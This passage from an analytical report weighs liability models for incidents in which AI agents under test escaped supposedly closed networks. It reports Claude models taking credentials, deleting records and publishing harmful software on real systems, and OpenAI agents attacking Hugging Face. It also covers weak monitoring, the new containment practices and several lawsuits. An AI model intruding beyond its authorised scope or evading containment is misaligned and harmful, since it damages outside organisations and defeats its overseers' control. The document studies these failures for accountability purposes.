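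Nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, and repeated the question in September because the company's first reply did not address it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that monitoring is hard because a test of hacking skills constantly produces suspicious activity, and the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That is about as rare as the breaches in the marketplace example, where nearly every alarm was false. But a monitor for a test that is meant to be closed only has to detect traffic leaving the network, not judge which attacks are legitimate.

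The organisations whose systems Claude entered bore the loss. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials, accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data and, according to the follow-up assessment, deleted records. In another case, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed Claude's activity. Anthropic said it was working with them to repair the damage, but neither its July statement nor Irregular's account mentions compensation.

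### How each firm described its share

Anthropic listed failings on both sides, saying either firm could have checked the internet access beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement doesn't commit it to pay anyone.

Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses" (Willison 2026). A person familiar with the matter said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta declined to give details of what its model had done (WUWM 2026). OpenAI used much the same words as Meta about a test of its own models, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini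 model had entered three companies' systems in May during another Irregular test (Willison 2026).

Irregular accepted that it had unintentionally left internet access on, and blamed the choice of company name on "human oversight". It also pointed out that the real website lacked common security practices, in effect giving the victim a small share of the blame. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular did not give the total number of incidents, or any dates or named owners for its fixes. Woodward's complaint is fair, and it matters for responsibility because the other firms' claims about Irregular's share of the blame are equally hard to check.

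"Misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration" also imply different things about who was at fault. If Irregular promised a closed network and then left it open, the case resembles variant 3, in which developer B broke a promise. If each firm only assumed that the other had the same setup in mind, the case resembles variant 1, in which nobody told the other firm about the 24 hours. Both descriptions could be accurate, because each customer had its own arrangement with Irregular.

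### What changed in agreements and checks

Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, then resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It published the practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Matter | In the tests that went wrong | Under the new practices |
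|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Both firms relied on the configuration | Closed by default, and verified before every evaluation |
| Wording of the instructions | "You have no internet access" (in substance) | "You should not access the internet" |
| Scope | No limits on where to look for the secret text | Targets, permitted actions and network boundaries stated |
| Monitoring | Mostly samples, after the run | Live, with power to end the run and alert a person |

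Testers should also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its intended target tends to look for another. Irregular plans to document each test's "setup, assumptions, and parameters" with its customers, and to check before each run whether a fictional name now matches a real one. Woodward noted that the name check helps only if the match arose after Irregular designed the test.

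The change of wording in the second row does the most to fix the underlying problem. "You have no internet access" is an environment assumption, and an agent that believes it may treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise. With "You should not access the internet", staying offline becomes a guarantee the agent is expected to keep, even when somebody has left the network open.

### The four views on the evaluations

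Suppose Anthropic had published an interface contract for these tests, with "the network is closed" as the assumption and "Claude attacks only simulated targets" as the guarantee. Once the assumption failed, the guarantee would no longer have bound Claude, and investigators applying the first view would have turned to Irregular. Anthropic came close to this defence in its July statement, where it described the incidents as nearer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a fault in the model's own dispositions).

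The follow-up assessment partly retracted that. Anthropic's researchers restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the recorded run and changed what it saw. It still attacked when given clearer signs that the network was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

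Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a closed network. Both the environment and the model therefore contributed, and blaming only the earliest error would overlook the model's part. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports this reading. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions, which can't be blamed on a false assumption about access. A promise not to attack strangers should hold even when strangers are assumed to be out of reach.

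The integrator view does better. Anthropic was the integrator because it combined its own model and instructions with Irregular's environment. The car industry's procedure would have required it to ensure that the environment met its needs, and it could have checked by trying to open a public website from inside the test. Irregular could have made the same check once for all its customers, which would have taken less work overall, though it was usually working to a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The firm that could most easily have prevented the problem was therefore probably not the integrator. The new practices sensibly give the check to the tester, while Anthropic promises closer scrutiny of its vendors.

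For the organisations that the models entered, joint liability is the most useful of the four views. They had no agreement with Anthropic or Irregular, so any terms between the two firms could not bind them. They also could not have known whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions or the network. An explainer in the Cyprus Mail notes that victims of such break-ins could sue several defendants, who could then claim against one another. But victims who have not noticed a break-in cannot claim until somebody tells them. In August, The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether any affected organisation was considering legal action.

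Irregular was the closest to a platform operator, because only it worked with all four developers and could have compared their runs. But it was also the supplier whose error was in question, and it delayed its account until the relevant customers had made their statements. An operator in that position needs an outside check. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that "misconfigurations" with testing partners were unacceptable when the stakes were this high, and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks.

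### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts, at the customers' direction, without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Amazon said it had warned Perplexity at least five times from November 2024 and had spent more than $5,000 on tools to keep the assistant out (*US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon*, 2026).

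Amazon had therefore stated its assumption that agents would declare themselves and enter only with its consent, and it was monitoring whether they did. Perplexity never accepted this assumption and relied on the customer's permission instead. The case resembles variant 2, except that one party was a website, not an agent. Neither firm accepted responsibility, and Amazon bore its own costs.

On 9 March, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the assistant out while the case continued. The judge found that the assistant had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the order. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was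 Waiting On* explains that the reasoning depended on how the assistant works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions, so those servers never contact Amazon's directly. *Who’s Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ruling also covered Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court's holding is confined to the facts presented. The ruling concerned a preliminary order, and the case went back to the district court. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear it. Because the ruling depended on who "accesses" a computer, it did not settle whether an agent must identify itself or whether a breach of the terms of service would support some other claim. It also did not address an agent that runs on its developer's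 servers and contacts a shop directly, as a purchasing agent that orders overnight might do.

Under the first view, Amazon would lose, because it had published a condition that Perplexity never accepted. Under the integrator view, the customer would be responsible, because the customer brought the assistant and the shop together. The appeals court's reasoning leads to a similar result, although few customers could tell whether their browser had announced itself as an agent. Joint liability adds little, because Amazon knew which firm it was dealing with and easily traced the cause.

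The platform view fares worst in practice, even though Amazon is an operator with clear rules. Amazon's customers had agreed to those rules but Perplexity had not, so without help from the courts Amazon would have to enforce them through technical barriers or against its own customers. Perplexity called Amazon's position an "alarming expansion" of an anti-hacking law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). The objection has some merit, because an operator that could use such a law to exclude any agent could exclude those that compete with its own. A narrower rule requiring agents to identify themselves would address Amazon's complaint about secrecy without giving it that power.

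### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly isolated internal environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This incident was separate from the OpenAI test that Irregular had run. OpenAI wrongly assumed that its own environment was contained, and Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI about this test.

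Casar's letter cites OpenAI's own report, which acknowledges that an internal team saw the agents communicating without authorisation in late May but that nobody escalated the matter. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had carried it out. OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use this sequence to argue for better rules on sharing information. OpenAI has since promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, although he worries about attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable.

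The first view offers almost no basis for assigning responsibility here, because OpenAI had made no promise to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had published no terms for OpenAI's tests. A claim would have to rely on general law. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, suggested at a discussion in October starting from negligence, product liability and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would also have to show intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion.

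The integrator view and joint liability both hold OpenAI responsible, since it built the agents, set up the environment and ran the test. It was the only firm in the chain, so there is no liability to divide. No platform operator governed both companies. Hugging Face needed to learn whose agents had attacked it, because a victim cannot use a right to claim from any firm in the chain without being able to name one. When the victim has no relationship with the developer, any of the four views would therefore need to be paired with a duty to report such incidents.

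### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The remedies it seeks include court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these as one violation each, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, so the court orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter more.

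The suit does little to divide responsibility between firms. The only companies it names so far are two OpenAI entities, though it leaves room to add 100 unnamed defendants. Its listed remedies do not include damages for Hugging Face. Two of its arguments would still affect other developers if a court accepted them.

The first concerns assumptions that a firm has reason to doubt. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen a flawed environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous. On that argument, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying it assumed isolation when it should have known that the assumption was unsafe. Under the pending AI Agent Accountability Act, it would similarly matter whether a developer had reason to know that its agent could hack.

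The second concerns public promises. The state treats OpenAI's general statements about safety as representations the company must answer for, even though Hugging Face had no agreement to enforce. This would give published commitments some force even when the victim never relied on them. It would also give lawyers more reason to advise their clients to publish as little as possible, which they may already be doing.

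OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a reasonable complaint about fairness but an awkward defence, because a danger that every lab knows about is foreseeable. Most of the other labs disclosed their incidents only after July, however, so those disclosures cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen before the attack, and the warning in late May is better evidence of that.

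No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Blycha and colleagues treat the case as a test of whether safeguards were adequate, and argue that, because similar incidents have been published, a deployer knows or ought to know that this kind of harm can happen. If they are right, the firms whose agents broke out in the first half of 2026 have a stronger claim to have been surprised than any developer that now runs a test without checking whether the network is closed.
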